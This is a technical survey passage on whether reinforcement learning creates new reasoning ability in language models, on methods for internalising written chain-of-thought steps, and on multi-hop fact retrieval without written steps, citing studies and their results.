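*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the strongest case that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Even a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

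Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised one-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found that the problems models could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they could newly solve.

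One explanation is that training concentrates the model's responses on a few successful approaches, so it rarely tries the others. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's, the base model still did better, so reduced variety explains only part of the difference.

A model given hundreds of attempts may also guess the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also right, and reports that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand. They examined 25 GSM8K questions that the base model solved in under 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. But they checked only six of the harder AIME problems,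 where guessing matters more, and found valid solutions to five. Guessing is therefore a more serious objection for competition problems than for school arithmetic. It does not apply to the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

One experiment helps show what the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the response, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed.

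| How the response was written | Accuracy, one attempt | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 3,248 tokens |
| Base model with the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4% | 6,217 tokens |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 6,504 tokens |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these produced 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the gain. Later choices were harder to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Evidently, the base model could do most of the reasoning but often took the wrong direction, and training had taught the trained model something about when to change course that a simple rule could not reproduce.

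### Longer training and harder problems

If a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing about that problem from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give this as one reason standard training seldom enables a model to solve problems beyond the base model's range. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to those problems, then resumed reinforcement learning.

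Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability probably came in part from the teacher. This fits another result from Yue and colleagues, who found that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

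Other studies expanded what a model could solve without a teacher:

- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems that the base model failed however often it tried. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% on some of them.
- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that the base model practically never solved the hardest problems in a controlled task, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved them reliably within 16. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, as STaR does, improved faster at first but then levelled off.
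- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models went on to solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, using arrangements of operations that they had not met before.

A likely explanation is that training first makes a model reliable on easier problems, and the model then combines the skills it learned from them often enough to solve some harder ones. But in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills while accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

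These findings conflict less than the opposing claims suggest. On standard mathematics tests, most of the gain from ordinary training runs comes from solutions that the base model already finds occasionally. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, reports 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The evidence for new ability comes mainly from artificial tasks, where researchers can choose problems the base model can't solve and train long enough to see a change.

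No number of failed attempts can prove that a base model lacks an ability. For example, a solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. Nobody could make practical use of a solution that rare, so training that makes it reliable creates an ability for a user's purposes, even if the base model could in principle have written the same text.

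### What training replaced

Whichever side of the dispute is right, training can get a model to write out its steps without being prompted, as current models do. Training can also do without rationales written by people, because the model can learn from its own successful attempts.

All of these methods still make the model write steps, and several make it write more, so training has not replaced the text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the few borrowed tokens that recovered most of the gain also nearly doubled the length of the responses. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was limited to about 8,000 tokens, its accuracy first fell as it learnt to shorten its reasoning, and recovered only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When the developers doubled the limit, the average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 training steps,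 and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

Length alone does not explain such gains, since forcing the word "Wait" into responses made them worse, and the model kept training while its length limit changed. These models learnt to reason by writing, so their scores do not measure what they could do without it. Before this training, DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% and could already write out reasoning. The rise to 77.9% therefore measures how much its written reasoning improved, not the gap that a text-free method would have to close. Removing the text takes a further stage of training, such as the one that *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) adds to phase out Quiet-STaR's written thoughts.

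## Training on written steps and then removing them

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) point out in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that written steps in training examples help a model learn how to do a task, while steps in its own answer give it a place to keep partial results. If a developer trains a model on written steps and then removes them, the model keeps what it learned but can no longer store partial results in its answer.

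### Rationales as a separate training task

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used rationales only as extra training material. They prompted the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to write a rationale for each training question, and used these rationales to train T5 models, which are also from Google but much smaller. A prefix on each question determined whether the T5 model had to write the answer or the rationale. Training reduced the errors on both tasks together:

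loss = answer loss + λ × rationale loss

The constant λ sets how much the rationales count. In use, every question gets the prefix for answers, so the model writes no steps.

The table gives results for a T5 model with 220 million parameters. The last column shows results when the model was trained to write the rationale and then the answer as one text. In ANLI and e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one passage follows from another.

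| Task | Trained on answers only | Rationales as a separate task | Rationale written before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 62.2% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 62.6% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| e-SNLI | 88.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| ANLI | 43.6% | 49.6% | 43.5% |

The share of the gap closed is not informative here, because writing the rationale before the answer added only 0.4 points on SVAMP and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The form of the answers may be one reason the rationale helped so little. In a word problem that Hsieh and colleagues give as an example, the answer is (11 × 15) − 16 rather than 149, so the model has to find the right expression but not calculate it, and written steps help most with calculation.

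The rationales evidently gave the model useful information about the task. With them, it needed only 75% of the CommonsenseQA examples and 80% of the SVAMP examples to beat a model trained on the full datasets with answers alone. The quality of the rationales mattered for arithmetic, since those from a 20-billion-parameter model raised SVAMP accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.9 for PaLM's. But the method doesn't require the model to carry out the steps internally when it answers, because writing the rationale is a separate task.

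### Copying a teacher's hidden states

The 2023 method of Deng and colleagues, which nearly matched written steps on some multiplication tasks but not on word problems, trains the model's hidden states directly. It has three stages:

1. A teacher model writes out its steps. A student model receives some of the teacher's hidden states in place of the text and learns to produce the answer from them.
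2. A separate network, the emulator, learns to predict those hidden states from the question alone.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the two together on the answers.

The teacher has a hidden state at every layer for every token it writes, more than the emulator can predict. The researchers therefore took one state per layer along a diagonal, from the lowest layer at the first token to the highest layer at the last. With these states, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on four-digit multiplication in validation. With only the states at the first token, before the teacher has written any working, it scored 29.9%, about the same as when it answers directly.

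Word problems are harder to handle this way because they often have several correct solutions. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, a teacher model may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, which produce different hidden states. An emulator that predicts the average of these states matches neither. Letting it select one of the alternatives raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

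The joint training in the last stage raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%, but it also moved the model's internal states away from the written steps it had learnt from. Before this stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards they could not.

### Removing a few tokens at a time

The 2024 method of Deng and colleagues, called stepwise internalisation, needs no teacher and no extra network. It starts with a model that has learnt to write all the steps z₁ to zₘ for a question x before the answer y. Training then continues with this loss:

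loss = −log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

Here s is the number of tokens removed from the start of the working, and it rises during training. When s reaches m, no working remains and the loss is −log P(y | x). A model trained to answer directly uses this loss from the beginning, so any difference between the two models comes from where their training started and the path it took.

The paper illustrates the method with 12 × 34, where the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. It writes each number with the lowest digit first.

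| Tokens removed | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 8 0 4 |

With two tokens removed, the model has to compute 12 × 4 = 48 in its hidden states, but it can still read 360 from its own text when it adds. With five removed, only the 3 of 360 remains in the text. With all six removed, the model must compute both products and their sum internally. For example, the middle digit of the answer requires 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1.

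For multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens of the written working in each epoch, or pass through the 808,000 training problems. The working for two nine-digit numbers has about 246 tokens, so removing all of it took about 31 epochs.

Each removal changes what the model has to do, which can make training collapse. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, keeps running estimates based on recent training, and these become misleading when a token is removed. The researchers therefore reset them at every removal. They also removed at least one extra token from about 2% of the examples, chosen at random, so that the model had some practice at the next stage before it began. In tests on seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero at some point even with both measures, but recovered. If either measure was left out, accuracy did not fully recover.

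Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed, as did removing tokens from the end of the working instead of the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the end is harder to remove because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions before the answer in which to compute them. Random starting conditions also affected the result, since only one of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers learnt the task.

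### Multiplication and word problems

The table shows the results after all the steps were removed. Phi-3 is a Microsoft model. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the models in every column.

| Model and task | No steps | Stepwise internalisation | Written steps | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit multiplication | 1% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
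| GPT-2 Small, 7-digit multiplication | 0% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

On nine-digit multiplication, the model answered 11 times as fast as one that wrote its steps, with almost the same accuracy. When GPT-2 Small reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication with the 2023 method, the researchers suggested that its 12 layers might be too few, but the same 12 layers were enough for nine digits with stepwise internalisation. The older method puts all the reasoning into the hidden states at one position, while stepwise internalisation lets the model spread it across the whole question.

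A likely reason word problems are harder is that each needs its own sequence of operations, and later ones often use earlier results, whereas multiplication always follows the same procedure and its partial products do not depend on one another. The amount of text removed does not explain the difference, because the GSM8K training examples contain only equations, typically about 20 tokens, which is less than a tenth of the working for nine-digit multiplication.

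A stronger model does not necessarily internalise more, either. Phi-3 gained the most from written steps, 46 points, but kept only 3 of those points after the steps were removed. Mistral 7B's 51% is more fairly compared with the 38% it reached after training on answers alone than with the 44% GPT-4 scored when prompted to answer directly.

GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps of 11-digit multiplication. With some of the written steps removed, it still answered correctly more than 70% of the time and was four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. A developer can therefore stop removing steps partway and keep the ones the model still needs.

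The training and test numbers for each task had the same number of digits. The model that scored 99% was trained to multiply pairs of nine-digit numbers, so its score does not show that it learnt to multiply numbers of any length.

### What ordinary training misses

Bai and colleagues compared a model that had internalised its steps with one trained only on answers. Both had two layers and were trained from scratch on 80,800 examples of four-digit multiplication. The internalised model got every test problem right. The answer-only model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Neither more training nor using 12 layers helped.

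The model trained on answers quickly learnt the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learnt the remaining four. These middle digits depend on many parts of the question at once. The fourth-lowest, for instance, depends on 10 of the 16 products of two digits. By then, only the errors on the middle digits were left for training to correct, yet they stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had settled into a solution that lacked the connections it needed between distant digits, and that small adjustments could not get it out.

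To check this, they changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how much the model's preference for each answer digit changed. In the internalised model, the answer digits responded to the question digits they should depend on, while the other model lacked some of these connections for the middle digits. They also trained a simple probe to read each column's total, such as the 28 in the tens column of 23 × 47, from the hidden states. The probe was much more accurate on the internalised model.

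Bai and colleagues also traced where the internalised model stores each partial product until it is used. The hundreds digit of the answer, for example, requires three: hundreds times units, tens times tens, and units times hundreds. The first layer computes the product of the first number's hundreds digit and the second number's units digit at the position of that units digit. It stores the other two at the position of the second number's hundreds digit. To produce the hundreds digit of the answer, the second layer attends to both positions and to a third that holds the products required for the carry. The model computes partial products like those a person would write, but in parallel rather than one after another.

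If the missing connections are the problem, then training should succeed when something else encourages them. Bai and colleagues tested this with an auxiliary loss, an additional quantity for training to reduce. They attached a small readout to two parts of the second layer and trained it to predict the column total at each digit of the answer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (readout − correct column total)²

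The two-layer model then reached 99% without training on any written steps, which is good evidence for their diagnosis. But the correct column totals are still intermediate results, and the researchers had to know which ones to supply. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy works only for multiplication.

### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that removing steps works for a simpler task, a version of parity. The input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, which is −1 if an odd number of those k bits are −1. The model has to learn from examples which k bits count.

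A transformer of fixed depth can compute parity, so the difficulty lies in finding the right weights. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Kim and Suzuki, which shows that a model trained on answers alone stays close to chance after any polynomial number of examples and training steps if each calculation of how to adjust the weights contains a small error. Training on written steps lets even a one-layer model learn parity under these conditions.

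The steps multiply the secret bits in pairs, then multiply those results in pairs, and so on. With 16 secret bits there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 results, and the last one is the answer. Removing them one at a time would take 15 stages. Huang and colleagues' schedule, Log-ICoT, hides a whole round of results at once. It has four stages, with 0, 8, 12 and then 14 results hidden. With k secret bits, it needs log₂ k stages instead of k − 1.

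The theorem covers a model with log₂ k layers, one for each round of multiplication. Each stage of training uses a new batch of examples and updates the weights once. The batch size has to grow slightly faster than n². For large enough n, the trained model almost certainly gives the right answer with all the steps hidden, and its error shrinks faster than any inverse power of n.

The proof depends on a design that suits the problem:

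- **Multiplication is built in.** Training changes only the attention weights. A fixed function converts the average of two bits into their product. If the bits are equal, their average is +1 or −1 and the function gives +1. If they differ, the average is 0 and it gives −1.
- **The order of the rounds is built in.** Fixed gates and a special attention mask assign each round of results to one layer. The model still has to learn which bits belong together.
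- **Weights are whole numbers.** Rounding after every adjustment prevents later stages from disturbing layers that have already learnt their round.
- **Blank positions remain.** A row of zeros replaces the hidden steps, so the finished model has one position in which to compute each result.

Under the last assumption, the finished model is similar to one that uses filler tokens, whereas Deng and colleagues' method removes the token positions as well as the text.

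Huang and colleagues tested their design with a four-layer model on 30 bits, 16 of them secret. The error jumped each time they removed more steps, then fell back to almost zero. After 2,000 training steps, the model answered every validation problem correctly, and each layer attended to the pairs of positions that the theory predicts.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for a one-layer model with no blank positions. They removed the steps one at a time, and the finished model is right on every possible input. Their design has even more of the answer built in, because a fixed function gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and the layer only has to learn which bits to add up. Both theorems show that steps can guide training to weights it would not otherwise find, but neither covers a model that also has to learn the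 operations.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues also ran experiments in which the model did have to learn the operations. In most of them, it went through a list of numbers and tracked the remainder of the running total after division by a fixed number. With division by 3, for example, the inputs 2, 1, 2 give the results 2, 0, 2. The lists had 15 to 25 numbers, and the models usually had four layers. Models trained only on the final result failed, while those that wrote every intermediate result succeeded. Models often still succeeded after these steps were removed, sometimes with a single layer.

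A four-layer model cannot have internalised 25 steps by doing one in each layer, so it must have found a method that works in parallel. Other results support this. For the same number of parameters, widening the model helped more than adding layers, and 25-layer models did poorly. Remainders after division by a prime such as 11 or 13 were also harder to internalise than those for 14, 15 or 16. A model can compute the remainders for 3 and 5 separately and combine them to get the remainder for 15, but 11 cannot be split up in this way.

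The parallel methods were less reliable on unfamiliar lists. On lists with unusually high or low totals, models that wrote their steps did almost as well as they did on ordinary lists. Models that had internalised the steps often did much worse, even if they were nearly perfect on ordinary lists. In two closely tracked runs, accuracy on unfamiliar lists fell as the researchers removed more tokens.

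They suspect that the model now has to find the remainder of a sum of many numbers, which it cannot learn well from typical lists. This is plausible because the totals of typical lists fall in a narrow range. If 25 numbers are each 0, 1 or 2 at random, their total falls between 17 and 33 in roughly 95% of cases, so a model that adds everything first gets little practice with totals of 5 or 45. A model that writes its steps only adds a remainder to the next number, so its sums are never above 4, and all of them come up often in training.

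Tsilivis and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues that found similar results for arithmetic in language models, with internalised reasoning that fitted particular patterns and failed to generalise more broadly. High accuracy on problems like those in training therefore does not show that a model has internalised the written procedure, because it may have learnt a different one that gives the same answers on typical problems.

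Keeping some examples with full working in the training data helps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on a random mixture of examples with long, short and no working, each with a hint about the length of the working. The model learnt to answer directly without the steps being removed gradually, and it could still write them out in full when given the hint for long working. When it did so, it handled unfamiliar lists better than a model trained by gradual removal.

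### Training on reasoning, then switching it off

In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefit of long written reasoning without the text. Their method, 3TF, uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have one mode that writes a long block of reasoning before the answer and one that doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 100,000 mathematics problems with full reasoning. When they used the trained models, they began each reply with an empty reasoning block so that the model went straight to its answer.

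The results below are for the 14-billion-parameter model. It gets one attempt per problem on GSM8K, four on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, and 16 on AIME 2024, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right.

| Test | Reasoning off | 3TF | Reasoning on | Share of gap closed | Average tokens (off, 3TF, on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 92% | 247, 275, 1,525 |
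| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 95% | 803, 1,613, 3,748 |
| Olympiad | 67.3% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 73% | 1,791, 4,968, 9,675 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.6% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 90% | 3,153, 10,280, 13,253 |

The token counts show that the 3TF model still reasoned in text, but much of that reasoning had moved from the reasoning block into the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, yet the model wrote more than 10,000 tokens to reach one, 78% of what it wrote with reasoning on. Wu and colleagues also counted words common in written reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "check". On AIME there were about 5 per problem with reasoning off, 34 with 3TF and 230 with reasoning on.

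Another of their experiments suggests that the model needed this text to solve hard problems. They added examples without reasoning to the 8-billion-parameter model's training data, which shortened its AIME responses from 7,961 tokens to 1,642. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 43.3%, below the 50.0% the original model scored with reasoning off.

GSM8K provides better evidence that training on reasoning can improve short answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 89.9% to 93.0%, while its responses stayed at about 240 tokens. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning gave only 90.0%. But 240 tokens is enough to write out the solution to a school problem, so the model may have learnt to write better steps rather than to do more of them internally. The "reasoning off" scores do not measure direct answers, and the shares in this table are not comparable with those for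 stepwise internalisation.

### Where the steps come from, and how many a model can lose

Stepwise internalisation needs a rationale for every training problem. A simple program can write the rationales for multiplication. GSM8K has about 7,000 training problems, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 generate more, bringing the total to 378,000.

Some models have learnt long multiplication without written steps, but they needed other help. MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, reached 90% on five-digit numbers after training on 50 million examples that became gradually harder. GPT-2 Small, which is about a seventeenth of the size, did better with stepwise internalisation and 808,000 examples. Deng and colleagues also report that Shen and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing shorter and longer multiplications, whereas stepwise internalisation failed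 at 11 digits. Easier problems can apparently replace written steps in part, perhaps because learning a short multiplication involves learning part of a longer one.

Gradual removal also takes more training as rationales get longer. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 13,000 tokens per AIME problem. Removing them all at eight tokens per epoch would take more than 1,600 passes through the training data. Halving the text at each stage, as in Log-ICoT, would take about 14 stages, but Huang and colleagues note that most reasoning lacks the structure that shows where to divide the steps in parity. Changing the schedule also cannot add layers to the model, so a long enough chain of dependent steps will not fit into one forward pass.

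## Chains of facts combined without written steps

A model can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, but it sometimes has to look up facts one after another. Suppose a model is asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. It must recall that Euler died at 76 before it can look up element 76, which is osmium. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model that writes 76 first can recall the facts one at a time, but a model that answers immediately must recall both, in order, in a single forward pass.

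### Why the order of the layers matters

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain why a model can have difficulty combining two facts without writing the intermediate step. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model retrieves Euler's age at death, 76, in layer 20 but stores facts about the chemical elements around layer 10. By the time it has retrieved the age, the computation has already passed the layers that could identify element 76 as osmium. If the model writes "76", the number enters the first layer on the next pass and reaches layer 10, where the model can look up the element.

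If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model that knows both facts should then answer at least half of such questions correctly, unless something besides layer order also prevents it.

However, a model can answer correctly without combining two facts. It may have memorised the combined fact from its training text, or the wording of the question may suggest the answer. Researchers therefore look for the linking fact inside the model, or control which facts the model is trained on.

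### Finding the linking fact inside the model

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The link here is Stevie Wonder. They checked two things:

- **Does the model recall the link?** They compared the prompt with one that named a different song, such as "Thriller". In about 70% of cases, the hidden states pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt named his song.
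- **Does the model use the link?** They adjusted a hidden state slightly towards Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this made the model's answer more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The models passed both tests on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance (50% on each test). But they passed one test about 60% of the time and the other about 70%, so they would pass both on about 42% of prompts even if the two successes were unrelated. The tests also record only the direction of a change, not its size. They show that a path through the singer exists, but not that it usually determines the answer.

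The evidence was much stronger for some of the 52 types of question, such as those asking for the national anthem of a country led by a named president. Larger models recalled the link more often (71% at 7 billion parameters and 78% at 70 billion), but they were no better at using it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, identified the layers at which the two lookups occur. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what each state represented. One of their questions asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the link is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered such questions correctly, the link first became readable at around layer 8 on average and the answer at around layer 17. The researchers had removed questions that the model could still answer when part of the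 wording was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", which makes simple shortcuts less likely.

They then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. In four of the six models, the link appeared later in these failures than in the successes. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it appeared at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9. To test whether the link had come too late, the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. But there are nearly 500 such choices in a 32-layer model, and the researchers picked the successful ones afterwards, so some of these corrections may be due to chance.

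Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides more direct evidence. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, as expected if the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital. Balesni and colleagues note that the study also found shortcuts operating alongside this two-step path.

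In longer chains, the steps can become readable out of order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Biran and colleagues' reading method to questions that needed up to four facts. On two-hop questions, the link became readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first link at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and later selects among them. The early answer may also come from a direct association with the question's wording, so a correct answer to a long question about real facts is weak evidence that the model followed a chain.

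*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, by Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), looks for silent steps mainly through a model's outward behaviour. It scores whether a model given a neutral prompt behaves more as it does when writing steps or when answering at once, using measures such as its uncertainty about each next token and its consistency on reworded questions. On 50 GSM8K problems, two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models behaved more as they did when writing steps. However, the neutral prompt did not stop them from writing at length. On StrategyQA, their median answers under that prompt were 254 and 1,012 tokens long, compared with 6 for direct answers. The researchers adjusted the score for length, but it may still reflect reasoning visible in the text. They describe the result as consistent with latent reasoning, not as proof of it.

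### Accuracy on questions with two to four facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt, who also ran the arithmetic tests with filler tokens, measured how often models answer such questions correctly. The questions combine facts that seldom appear together. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. The filler tokens were the numbers from 1 to 300.

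| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning. Assuming Gemini 3 Pro would do equally well with written steps, filler closed about 28% of the gap between its scores without and with those steps on two-hop questions, and 20% on three-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than Claude's because Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but still sees a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

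The models are unlikely to have succeeded by memorising these combinations, since few texts connect technetium with a chemistry prize. How well a model knows each fact matters. Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

Another comparison distinguishes recalling several facts from recalling them in sequence. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and posted two test questions on the prediction market Manifold. The first is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, which gives 92 + 76 = 168. A model can look up both numbers in parallel. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The second is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer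 is lead, element 82, which the model has to look up after doing the addition. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

The same pattern held across larger sets of similar questions. With each question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right, but only 7.3% of answers right when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. With filler, Gemini scored 89.0% and 36.0%. The sets used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops. The main difficulty is the lookup, which cannot start until the sum is known.

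The difficulty also depends on whether the facts are in the prompt. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model could therefore follow several links without writing them down, as long as it could find each one in the prompt by matching text. Recalling the facts in sequence from its parameters was much harder.

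### Invented facts learnt in separate documents

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues invented facts about people and cities that no model had seen before. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the two facts in each chain, placing them in separate documents and using 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the 693 chains, they also trained the models on the combined question, with and without written steps. They tested the models on the combined question for the other 243 chains, for example by asking in which city Russ's spouse was born.

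The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the spouse's name. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could check gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another test question.

To try to remove the obstacle of layer order, Balesni and colleagues then trained facts about marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, so that they were in the right order for the question. The model still failed. They also tried rewarding it for having the spouse's name in its hidden state at layer 10. It learnt to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

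They suggest this happens because a model represents a name differently when it is about to write it than when it reads it. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay, and training on Hay's birthplace teaches it what to do when Hay is in the input. The internal signal for producing Hay may not work as the input for the next lookup. Writing the name solves this problem because the model then reads it as ordinary input.

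The result changed when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly answered about 20% of these combined questions without written steps. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

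A model cannot have memorised a fact about someone who doesn't exist, so this is good evidence that models sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. Clues in the names could still have helped a little. For example, one invented person born in Finland is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, though a model couldn't work out someone's favourite programming language from their surname.

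### What the training text has to contain

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer a general account of when written steps help. Training text is local, meaning that each document covers a small group of closely related things. For example, a page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages give the climate of France's capital. A model can connect things that never appear together by going through something that appears with both.

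In terms of probability, suppose A influences B and B influences C, but A affects C only through B. Then

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) P(B|A), summed over every possible value of B

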